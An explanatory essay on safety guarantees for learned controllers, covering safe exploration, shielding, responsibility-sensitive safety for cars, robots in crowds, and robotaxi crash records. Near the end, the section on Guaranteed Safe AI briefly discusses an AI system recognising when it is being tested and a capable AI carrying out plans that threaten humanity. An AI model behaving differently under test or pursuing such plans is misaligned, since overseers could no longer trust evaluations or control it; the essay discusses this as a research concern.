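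Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* that safety-critical systems such as cars need failure probabilities below one in 100 million, while most learned error bounds are designed for one in a thousand at best. They studied recordings of motorway traffic, where the model error comes from other drivers, and found that common uncertainty models either assumed the wrong distribution or needed an infeasible amount of data to be accurate at such low probabilities. A model that is well calibrated for everyday errors can therefore still be badly wrong about the rare ones that cause accidents.

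### Learning the dynamics from inside the safe set

If the old policy stays near the target, the designer has to collect data further out, where the model may be wrong. The safest way is to expand the known region a little at a time. In the running example, suppose the designer knows that the model error is zero at the target and changes by at most 0.3 per unit of state. The worst possible error is then $0.3|x|$, and with the disturbance included, the safe set extends to 1.8. The designer can drive the system to 1.8, measure the error there repeatedly and find that it is only 0.18. This lowers the worst-case error beyond 1.8, so the safe set grows to 2.52. Further rounds extend it to 2.81 and 2.92, approaching the true limit of 3, and the system never leaves the true safe set.

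The assumed rate of change makes this possible, and that rate does not come from the data. If the designer had assumed that the error changes by at most 0.05 per unit, the first safe set would have been 3.6, already too large.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, developed this idea into a method for learning a policy and its dynamics together. They split the dynamics into a known equation and an unknown error, and estimate the error with a *Gaussian process*. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction $\mu$ for every state and action, along with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that is small near the data and grows away from it. The method assumes that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

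$$\|f(x,u) - \mu(x,u)\| \le \beta\,\sigma(x,u)$$

at every state and action at once, and after every update.

The method certifies a policy by checking a Lyapunov function $V$ on a grid of states. At each grid point, the highest value $V$ could have at the next step, given the uncertainty, must be lower than its current value by a margin that covers the gaps between grid points. The largest set $V \le c$ that passes is a region from which the system provably returns to the target. The method then searches this region for the state and action with the most uncertain outcome, among those sure to keep the system in the region. It tries that action, updates the Gaussian process, improves the policy and recalculates the region.

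Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with the stated probability, exploration never takes the system out of the true region of attraction. They also prove that after a finite number of measurements it has explored at least as much as a comparison method that knows the next value of $V$ to a chosen accuracy. The proofs need several things in advance:

- The dynamics have no random disturbance, and the designer can observe the full state, possibly with measurement noise.
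- The dynamics, the policy and $V$ change at limited rates that the designer knows.
- The unknown error belongs to a class of smooth functions, and the designer knows a bound on its complexity.
- A first policy already stabilises the system in some small region.
- A suitable Lyapunov function is available.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the policy based on it pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, a neural network policy had a much larger certified region and performed far better, and the pendulum never fell during learning. To learn this quickly, they fixed $\beta$ at 2, because the theoretical value was too conservative. With this setting, the interval has a high probability of being right at any single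 state, but not at every state simultaneously, so the theorem's full guarantee does not apply to the experiment.

### Successors to the 2017 method

The exploration theorem assumes that the experimenter can bring the system to any chosen state in the region. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for such resets. At every stage, its method keeps the set of all models consistent with the data and executes only plans that are safe and return to a known safe set under every one of them. Within those limits, it aims for states that would be informative according to at least one of the models. The system either reaches such a state, where the measurement is useful, or ends up somewhere else, in which case the discrepancy shows where that model was wrong.

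In simulated car racing and drone flight, this method's accumulated shortfall from ideal performance was about a tenth that of two simpler approaches, one that did not learn and one that explored first and optimised afterwards. Computing a control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on a laptop processor. The guarantee requires a hard bound on the noise and a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics.

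Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the data that any such method needs. It depends on how smooth the dynamics are. For the smoothest class they study, the requirement grows a little faster than $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of performance. For a rougher class it grows as

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{\,2 + n/\nu}}$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables and $\nu$ measures smoothness. With six state variables and $\nu = 2.5$, a common choice, halving the permitted loss multiplies the worst-case requirement by about 21. For comparison, the factor for estimating a linear system's matrices was 4.

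Another successor, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026), combines a Gaussian process with the shielding method described earlier. Its method predicts an ellipsoid of possible states for each step of the backup plan. The learned policy may act only if all the ellipsoids avoid the forbidden states and the last one lies inside a known invariant set. The designer has to supply the backup policy and this set, which normally takes some knowledge of the dynamics.

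The table compares the results at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with those of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that limits only expected violations.

| Task | Reward with shield | Safe with shield | Reward, PPO-Lagrangian | Safe, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole at a target speed | 30.7 | 100% | 171 | 81% |
| Car in a valley with a wall | 91.3 | 100% | 73.2 | 88% |
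| Navigation past an obstacle | 22.9 | 100% | 34.2 | 0% |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 100% | 22.9 | 0% |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1,000 | 100% | 624 | 0% |

The shielded policy was safe in all ten tasks by the end of training, but violations occurred early on, before the Gaussian process had enough data to be well calibrated. On Hopper, the robot stayed upright because the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the backup policy earned the reward of 1,000. The ellipsoids are also smaller than the stated probability requires, because Goodall sets their size from a one-dimensional bell curve. For the four state variables of the cart and pole, an ellipsoid meant to miss 0.001% of outcomes misses about 0.11%, though many of the states outside it will be safe anyway.

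Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, so methods for more complex robots often use an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained to predict the same thing. Where the networks disagree, the model probably lacks data. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety filter entirely inside such a model and treats both failures and highly uncertain regions as forbidden. The filter allows more as new data make the model more certain. The method needs only some initial data and a definition of failure.

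None of the ten runs on a cart and pole had more than one failure during training. On both this task and a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. Performance on the walker soon stopped improving, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expanding the region of certainty in so many dimensions. Their evidence is experimental, since no theorem bounds the ensemble's errors.

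In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) put the uncertainty into a barrier function instead. They trained an ensemble of networks on a million recorded transitions from simulated robots with a speed limit, then ran a barrier filter with a safety margin proportional to the predicted noise. Over a million further steps, there were fewer violations than with three standard methods, but some still occurred. The margin has two weaknesses. It averages the noise that each network predicts but leaves out the disagreement between networks, so it does not necessarily widen where data are missing. The published formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state. With a speed limit, this lowers the predicted speed and makes the filter less cautious.

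### Policies trained on a simplified model

Sometimes the designer knows exactly what the model leaves out. A quadrotor moves sideways by tilting, and training is easier if the policy can set the tilt angle instantly in the model. On the real machine, a separate inner controller takes time to turn the aircraft to the commanded angle.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, bound the loss of safety when such a policy moves to the full system without further training. If the policy breaks a limit with probability at most $\delta$ on the simplified model, then on the full system

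$$P(\text{safe for the whole run}) \ge 1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $e_0$ is the expected gap between the commanded and actual angles at the start, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of this gap that remains after each step. $D$ is the expected total change in the policy's commands during the run, $\beta$ is how much each change adds to the gap, and $L$ is how strongly the gap affects the aircraft's movement. The sum of the gap's effects over all steps is finite because each gap decays geometrically.

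With $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.05$, $e_0 = 0$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 1$, a fast inner controller ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives a guarantee of 92.5%, and a slow one ($\alpha = 0.9$) gives 72.5%. If the policy keeps changing its commands, $D$ grows with the length of the run until the guarantee falls to zero. Designers can compensate by training with a smaller $\delta$ or limiting how fast the commands can change.

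In the simulation, the quadrotor had to fly to a target without crossing a vertical boundary. Rabiei and colleagues trained one policy on four state variables and tested it on the full six with many inner controllers, using 100 starting states for each. Failures occurred only when the inner controller was both slow (a natural frequency of 5 radians per second or less) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of 0.6 or less). The trend fits the theorem, but the test does not check the formula because the simulated equations contain no noise. Without noise, no finite $L$ exists, since the theorem treats two different next states as completely different outcomes, however close they are.

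### Keeping the old policy where the model is poor

If a system already has an acceptable policy, another way to deal with model error is to change that policy only where the model is accurate enough to justify it. The high-confidence methods in the section on historical data accept or reject a new policy as a whole. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) give a method that decides state by state whether to change the policy. They call a policy safe if its return is at least as high as the old one's, which is different from avoiding forbidden states.

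If $\rho(\pi, \xi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under model $\xi$, and $\Xi$ contains every model within the error bounds, the method looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\xi \in \Xi}\,\big(\rho(\pi,\xi) - \rho(\pi_{\text{old}},\xi)\big)$$

The old policy scores zero, so the best policy can never score less. Comparing both policies under the same model $\xi$ is important. In one of the paper's examples, the new policy earns 11 if an uncertain event goes well and −9 if it goes badly, while the old policy earns 10 or −10, so the new policy is better by 1 in either case. A more traditional test rejects the improvement because it compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the old policy's best case, 10.

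The best policy may choose its actions at random. Suppose one action gains 1 over the old policy under the first possible model and nothing under the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin gains 0.5 on average under either model.

Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Petrik and colleagues therefore use an approximation that treats the old policy's transitions as known exactly. This is reasonable when the old policy has been recorded many times, but the strict guarantee no longer holds if those transitions are wrong too. In a test on a small grid, a policy computed as if the model were correct was sometimes much worse than the old policy when data were scarce. The approximate method avoided this and still found improvements.

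Their second test shows how partial knowledge of the dynamics reduces the need for data. A battery owner buys and sells electricity at changing prices. The physics of charging are well known, so only the movement between ten price levels is uncertain, instead of the outcomes of all 1,000 combinations of state and action. Petrik and colleagues give a formula for the error after $N$ observations of each combination:

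$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\,\ln\frac{|X|\,|A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}$$

where $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $e$ is the total difference between the estimated and true transition probabilities. For $e = 0.1$ with 95% confidence, the ten price levels need about 24,000 observations in total. If the battery's physics were unknown as well, and the 1,000 combinations came from 100 states and 10 actions, the total would be about 16 million.

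*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) applies the fallback while the system is running. The method starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old recordings, and a budget for the expected cost of violations. Before the new policy takes each action, the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then switching to the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty. If the budget is 1 and the system has used 0.4, the new policy continues when the estimate is 0.5, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 0.7.

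Most of the training happens in the learned model, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The new policy then receives only the reward the cautious policy is expected to earn from there, so it learns to avoid the handover when it can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive round three tyres to reach a goal, with 60 control steps per second. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the physics of the car. In five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the cautious one, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training. The method's theorem limits the expected cost and assumes well-calibrated uncertainty. In the experiments, they estimated this uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble.

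## What can be guaranteed when people are part of the system

Engineers can measure a physical model's errors and include a bound on them in the disturbance. This approach usually fails when people are part of the system, because their intentions are hidden, they adapt to the policy, and a bound wide enough to cover everything they might do leaves almost no safe action. The remaining guarantees depend on how people behave, or on how they have behaved so far.

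### Why a person is not an ordinary disturbance

An intention is part of the state, because it affects what happens next, but no sensor measures it. Software can only infer it from behaviour, which is often ambiguous. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021) uses artificial data to show how many observations remain ambiguous at the error rate of one in 100 million that a car would need. Suppose that cars about to turn at a junction are on average two standard deviations slower than cars going straight on, that both kinds are equally common, and that their speeds follow bell curves. Software could then rule out a turn with that confidence only if a car were more than eight standard deviations faster than the average for cars going straight on, which in practice never happens. The averages would have to be about six standard deviations apart for a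 typical car's speed to show, with the same confidence, whether it will turn.

People also respond to the policy, so data recorded under one policy may not apply to the next. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a traffic simulator that predicts one driving policy's accident rate almost perfectly. Engineers then change the policy, and once in 100 million cases the new one makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may well lack that reaction, because the old policy never provoked it. Replaying recorded disturbances works for gusts of wind but fails here for the same reason. (The insulin experiment escaped the problem because a simulator played the patient, and it could not start eating differently when the doses changed.)

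The cautious alternative is to treat the person as a worst-case disturbance, but then the safe set is often empty. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small quadcopter sharing a room 3.66 metres square with a person who walks at about 1 m/s. The quadcopter flies at no more than 0.25 m/s in each direction and must not pass over the person at any height. From the middle of the room, the person can reach any point within 2.6 seconds. A person who wanted a collision could always cause one, so Hamilton-Jacobi reachability would correctly mark every state in the room as unsafe, even though hardly anyone walks with that aim.

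### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies how such a planner behaves in crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. The paper calls this the *freezing robot problem*.

When a robot predicts each person's movement separately, the range of possible positions grows with every step until the ranges cover the whole floor. Many researchers therefore tried to predict individuals more precisely, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) proves that even perfect predictions would not keep the cost of the robot's path low in a dense crowd. In the proof, the planner knows everyone's path in advance and looks for the robot path with the lowest cost, which counts length and any collisions. Since the other paths are fixed, each extra person takes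 up some of the free floor, and the lowest possible cost grows without limit as the crowd gets denser. Adding uncertainty raises the cost further.

Suppose three people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast down a corridor 2.5 metres wide, leaving four gaps of 0.25 metres. A robot 0.6 metres wide cannot fit through any of them, however well it predicts the people's paths. If the three moved close together to one side, they would leave a metre free. People often make room for each other this way, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot rely on it.

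Assuming that everyone will give way to the robot would get it moving again, but Trautman rejects this as dangerous. The thesis instead treats the robot as one more walker and predicts all the paths jointly. It starts with separate predictions and then, for every pair of walkers at every moment, multiplies the probability of a combination of paths by

$$1-\alpha\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

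where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ is roughly how close pedestrians normally pass, and $\alpha$ is between 0.9 and 0.99. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the factor is 0.01 for two walkers in the same spot, 0.40 at a distance of $h$ and 0.99 at $3h$. The most probable combinations are those in which everyone, including the robot, makes a little room. If someone does not give way, the robot's observations of that person soon outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and it goes round.

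Trautman tested cooperative planners in 488 runs through a Caltech dining hall at busy times. With nearly one person per square metre, the best one did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A widely used reactive method, which responds to obstacles as they appear, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

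These results are success rates without supporting proofs. The cooperative robot heads for gaps that do not exist yet, which a filter based on a worst-case invariant set would never allow. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) instead steered the robot away from zones where it was likely to freeze. They report more than 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios, again without a guarantee about what the pedestrians do.

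Many filters use stopping as their backup plan, so freezing affects safety as well as convenience. According to Caltech, passers-by generally ignored a robot that moved with purpose but started harassing it once it paused. Sometimes a crowd gathered and the robot could not start moving again. A backup policy that is safe among walls and furniture can therefore be less safe among people.

### A safe distance that depends on the driver ahead

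Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), which aims to guarantee that an automated car never causes an accident. It does not aim for absolute safety, because a car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no action that guarantees nobody will hit it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. RSS turns the legal duty of care into formal rules about following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding accidents that others have set in motion.

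For following distance, the worst case is that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at up to $a$, and then brakes at $b_r$ or more. If the front car never brakes harder than $b_f$, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

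Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a delay of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs up to $10 + 0.25 + 36.75 = 47$ metres to stop. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 25 metres before stopping, so the gap must be at least 22 metres.

The rear car can follow any policy, learned or not, while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes too small, the car has the response time to react, and must then brake at 6 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not start again until the gap is safe. It can be proved by induction that a car following these rules never hits the car in front. This resembles model predictive shielding with braking as the backup policy, except that a formula replaces the simulation. The car can check each neighbour separately and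 obey the strictest of the resulting limits, which keeps the computation small in heavy traffic.

The proof assumes that the driver in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², which the rear car cannot check. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 20 metres. In the worst case, the rear car then hits it at 7.7 m/s (about 28 km/h), even though the rear car followed every rule.

A higher limit would protect against this but require longer gaps. If the front car might stop instantly, the last term disappears and the gap must be 47 metres. A lane of 5-metre cars at this speed carries about 2,700 cars an hour with 22-metre gaps but about 1,400 with 47-metre gaps. Other drivers would also tend to move into the longer gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the limits, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others.

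They also show that there would be no accidents if all road users kept to the assumptions and responded properly. On real roads, the guarantee only determines who is to blame. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) states the corresponding theorem as a promise that whoever follows the policy will not be held responsible. The paper also shows that delays complicate this, because two cars' estimates of when the situation became dangerous may differ, and it is not obvious that such a moment always exists.

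*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to verify that cars obeying the following-distance rules do not collide, then translated the verified model into code in a way that preserves the proof. But a theorem prover can't establish how hard the driver ahead will brake, so the guarantee relies on an assumption about that driver's behavior.

### Predictions that widen after unexpected behaviour

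A fixed limit is too cautious for most people and too optimistic for a few. Fisac and colleagues let the robot adjust its caution to the person in front of it. Their model assumes that people usually choose actions that help them reach a goal:

$$P(u \mid x) \propto e^{\beta Q(x,u)}$$

Here $Q$ measures how well action $u$ serves the presumed goal, such as walking directly to a door. If $\beta$ is large, the person almost always takes the best action. If $\beta$ is zero, every action is equally likely. Researchers usually interpret $\beta$ as the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as confidence in the model. A person who walks round a coffee spill the robot cannot see is behaving sensibly, even though the model does not account for the spill.

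The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them with every observed movement. An example with only two values shows how quickly its predictions change. Suppose $\beta$ is either 10 or 0.05, the robot initially gives 99.5% to the higher value, and the person can either walk straight on or take a detour half a metre longer. The predicted chance of a detour is 0.9%. It rises to 14% after one detour and 48% after a second. With the 1% collision threshold that Fisac and colleagues use, the quadcopter could at first plan to fly where the detour leads, but would have to choose another route after the person's first detour.

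The planner combines these predictions with a worst-case bound on how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path. It uses the bound to find every position where the person would be close enough for a collision, then adds up the predicted probabilities of those positions. The worst-case guarantee therefore covers only the robot's own dynamics, because the person's motion is described by probabilities that are only as accurate as the model that predicts them.

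Two simplifications make this probability less reliable. To save time, the planner uses the highest collision risk at any single moment as the risk for the whole flight. If ten moments each have a 1% risk, the total risk can be anywhere from 1% to 10%, but the planner treats it as 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this can underestimate the risk and rely on constant replanning to correct for it. They also assume that the person does not react to the robot, so the method handles hidden intentions but not adaptation.

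In the experiments, 16 people walked a total of 48 paths, and a simulated quadcopter then flew among replays of the recordings. When people walked directly to a known goal, adjusting the confidence made little difference. When they avoided a spill the robot did not know about, the adaptive version generally kept further away than versions with a fixed $\beta$ of 10 or 0.05, and also arrived sooner. When they headed for an unknown goal, the adaptive version kept a similar distance but arrived several seconds sooner. Replayed people cannot respond to the quadcopter, so these tests do not check the method's main assumption that people don't react to the robot, and 48 runs are also too few to establish a low collision rate.

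### Contracts learned from data

Cheng's thesis explains why the target for a car is as low as one in 100 million. Suppose a guarantee can fail with probability $\delta$ in each two-second planning window. With $\delta = 0.001$, the car could have a violation every 33 minutes, and with one in a million, every 23 days. The target corresponds to more than six years of continuous driving per violation, and Cheng estimates that human drivers do at least that well. Published methods using models like Fisac and colleagues' went no lower than $\delta = 0.01$.

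A learned margin for uncertainty helps. Cheng simulated a robot among 3 to 12 other agents, about half of which ignored everyone else. In 1,000 trials, a standard barrier filter led to collisions in 15% and a filter that allowed for learned uncertainty in 1.5%, with almost no loss of efficiency. But a 1.5% collision rate is still far too high for a car, and the motorway study in the previous section suggests that better statistical models of drivers are unlikely to lower it enough.

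Cheng gives people loose responsibilities instead of treating them as a source of random noise. Under an *assume-guarantee contract*, the robot will behave safely if the other agents behave in a certain way. In one of Cheng's examples, two cars each choose one of three actions and collide if they choose the same one. If the other car could choose any of the three, no action is guaranteed to be safe for our car. But if the other car's signal commits it to avoiding one of them, our car can safely take that one.

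The planner links each signalled intention to an obligation, which is a set of actions the other driver is expected to choose from, and learns the limits of that set from data. RSS has a similar structure, but its obligations are fixed numbers that apply to everyone. Learned obligations can match local habits more closely, so they should leave the car more room to act.

How often people break the contract is again a statistical problem. If they do so in one encounter in 10,000 and the car has 200 encounters a day, the assumption fails every 50 days on average. Not every breach leads to a crash, and it helps if the robot can recognise one in time. The breach rate still has to be measured, and Cheng's highway demonstration could not measure it because the simulated cars were themselves running the planner.

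### Drivers who learn that the car always yields

People may also break a contract because they benefit from doing so. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2022) models drivers who care about their own short-term reward and learn from repeated encounters with automated cars. Each side can yield or push ahead. If the automated car always yields, a driver gains by pushing ahead, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the share of drivers who yield then falls to zero. They cite earlier experiments in which people exploited bots that always cooperated.

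In the simulations, two cars meet on a narrow road with gravel on both sides, and the details vary to produce four types of interaction. The table shows the crash risk per encounter when the automated car always yields.

| Type | Typical situation | Risk if the driver yields | Risk if the driver pushes ahead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Junction with stop signs | 0.00078 | 0.00109 | +40% |
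| B | Narrow road with falling rocks | 0.00147 | 0.00134 | −9% |
| C | Changing lanes | 0.00058 | 0.00073 | +26% |
| D | Changing lanes at high speed | 0.00057 | 0.00044 | −23% |

The policy that looks safest at first becomes more dangerous in types A and C as drivers get used to it. It becomes safer in types B and D because a quick decision about who goes first reduces the time at risk or avoids sudden slowing.

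The remedy is an automated car that sometimes pushes ahead. In type A, a driver who meets a yielding car earns 65.5 by yielding and 96.8 by pushing ahead. If the automated car pushes ahead, the driver earns 17.9 by yielding but loses 69.2 by pushing ahead too. Yielding is therefore better for the driver on average as long as the automated car yields in less than about 74% of encounters. If the automated car yields in 73% of encounters and drivers learn to always yield, the risk is 0.00086, about a fifth lower than when the automated car always yields.

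This depends on assumed payoffs and on all drivers responding to them in the same way. It also conflicts with RSS, because pushing ahead in the simulation means ignoring the safety distance. A manufacturer would have to defend a policy that deliberately takes risks in a quarter of encounters to make drivers behave better on average, and a driver who had not yet adapted could be hurt. The model is more convincing as a warning about policies that always yield than as a guide to replacing them.

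### Evidence from miles driven

Since no theorem covers what other road users will do, the best evidence about automated cars in traffic is their crash record. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports figures from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Over about 271 million miles without a human driver, its cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, an 82% reduction. These numbers imply about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo.

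Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap. A count of 185 has a random error of about ±27 at the 95% level, so if the human figure is right, the true reduction is between about 79% and 85%. The choice of human drivers for the comparison matters more than this random error, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, cautions that the results depend on the method. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that data on automated car crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

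An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general finding. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) reports that the advantage is widest in Phoenix, so a figure from there should not be applied to a city with different roads and drivers.

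Waymo's 271 million miles are enough to measure the rate of injury crashes precisely, but not the rate of very rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a target of one death per billion hours of driving, which is 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this target would take about 90 billion miles without a death, over 300 times Waymo's total. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that any change to the planning software could introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking, the count would have to restart after each change.

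The record can also become invalid while the software stays the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them, the effect that Zhang and colleagues model. A company therefore has to keep comparing recent miles with earlier ones. Mileage still has a great advantage over a proof because it includes the reactions of real people without anyone having to write them down.

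### Proving a general-purpose AI safe

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees from cars and robots to AI systems that act throughout society. Testing can miss serious failures, they argue, especially if a system can recognise a test or an adversary is looking for weaknesses. Their *Guaranteed Safe AI* has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
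- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which provides a checkable proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

These correspond to the dynamics, the forbidden states and the certificate check in a control problem. The AI can remain a black box, as a neural network policy can behind a safety filter.

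Safety requirements are hard to specify when people are involved. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, someone has to define harm, and whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on the details of human cells.

One objection is that nobody has an adequate model of people and society, and perhaps nobody can have one. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, doubting that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable, since it would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is the worst-case approach again. The proof can be valid without predicting what anyone will do, but a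 set wide enough to be reliable may leave the AI with nothing useful to do, like the quadcopter in the room. Narrowing the set means assuming something about how people will behave, as RSS does with its braking limit.

They also answer the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is actually safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. But 99% safety over a million steps requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100 million, the level at which Cheng found learned models of drivers unreliable.

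Another of their replies is that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but a model accurate enough for a harmful plan to work once, along one route, may not be enough for a safety proof, which has to cover everything the AI might do. The knowledge behind the plan could also be stored in the AI's weights in a form no auditor can check.

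Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This seems to me their best reply, because people can dispute and monitor explicit assumptions. But the resulting guarantee may still be too weak to rely on.

The proposal does not require the same rigour in every model. A system could combine a very reliable model of its sensors with a much weaker model of the people around it, and the weaker model would then limit the overall guarantee wherever people affect safety.

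Research in 2025 and 2026 made more progress on guarantees for machines alone than on guarantees for systems that include people. The method of Prajapat and colleagues accepts only plans that are safe under every model consistent with the data, which is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. Neither this work nor the quadrotor proofs of Li and colleagues involved a person. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) builds on the method of Fisac and colleagues and speeds up the inference. Faster inference shortens the time a robot relies on a wrong prediction, but the robot still has to detect a person's unexpected step before it can respond.
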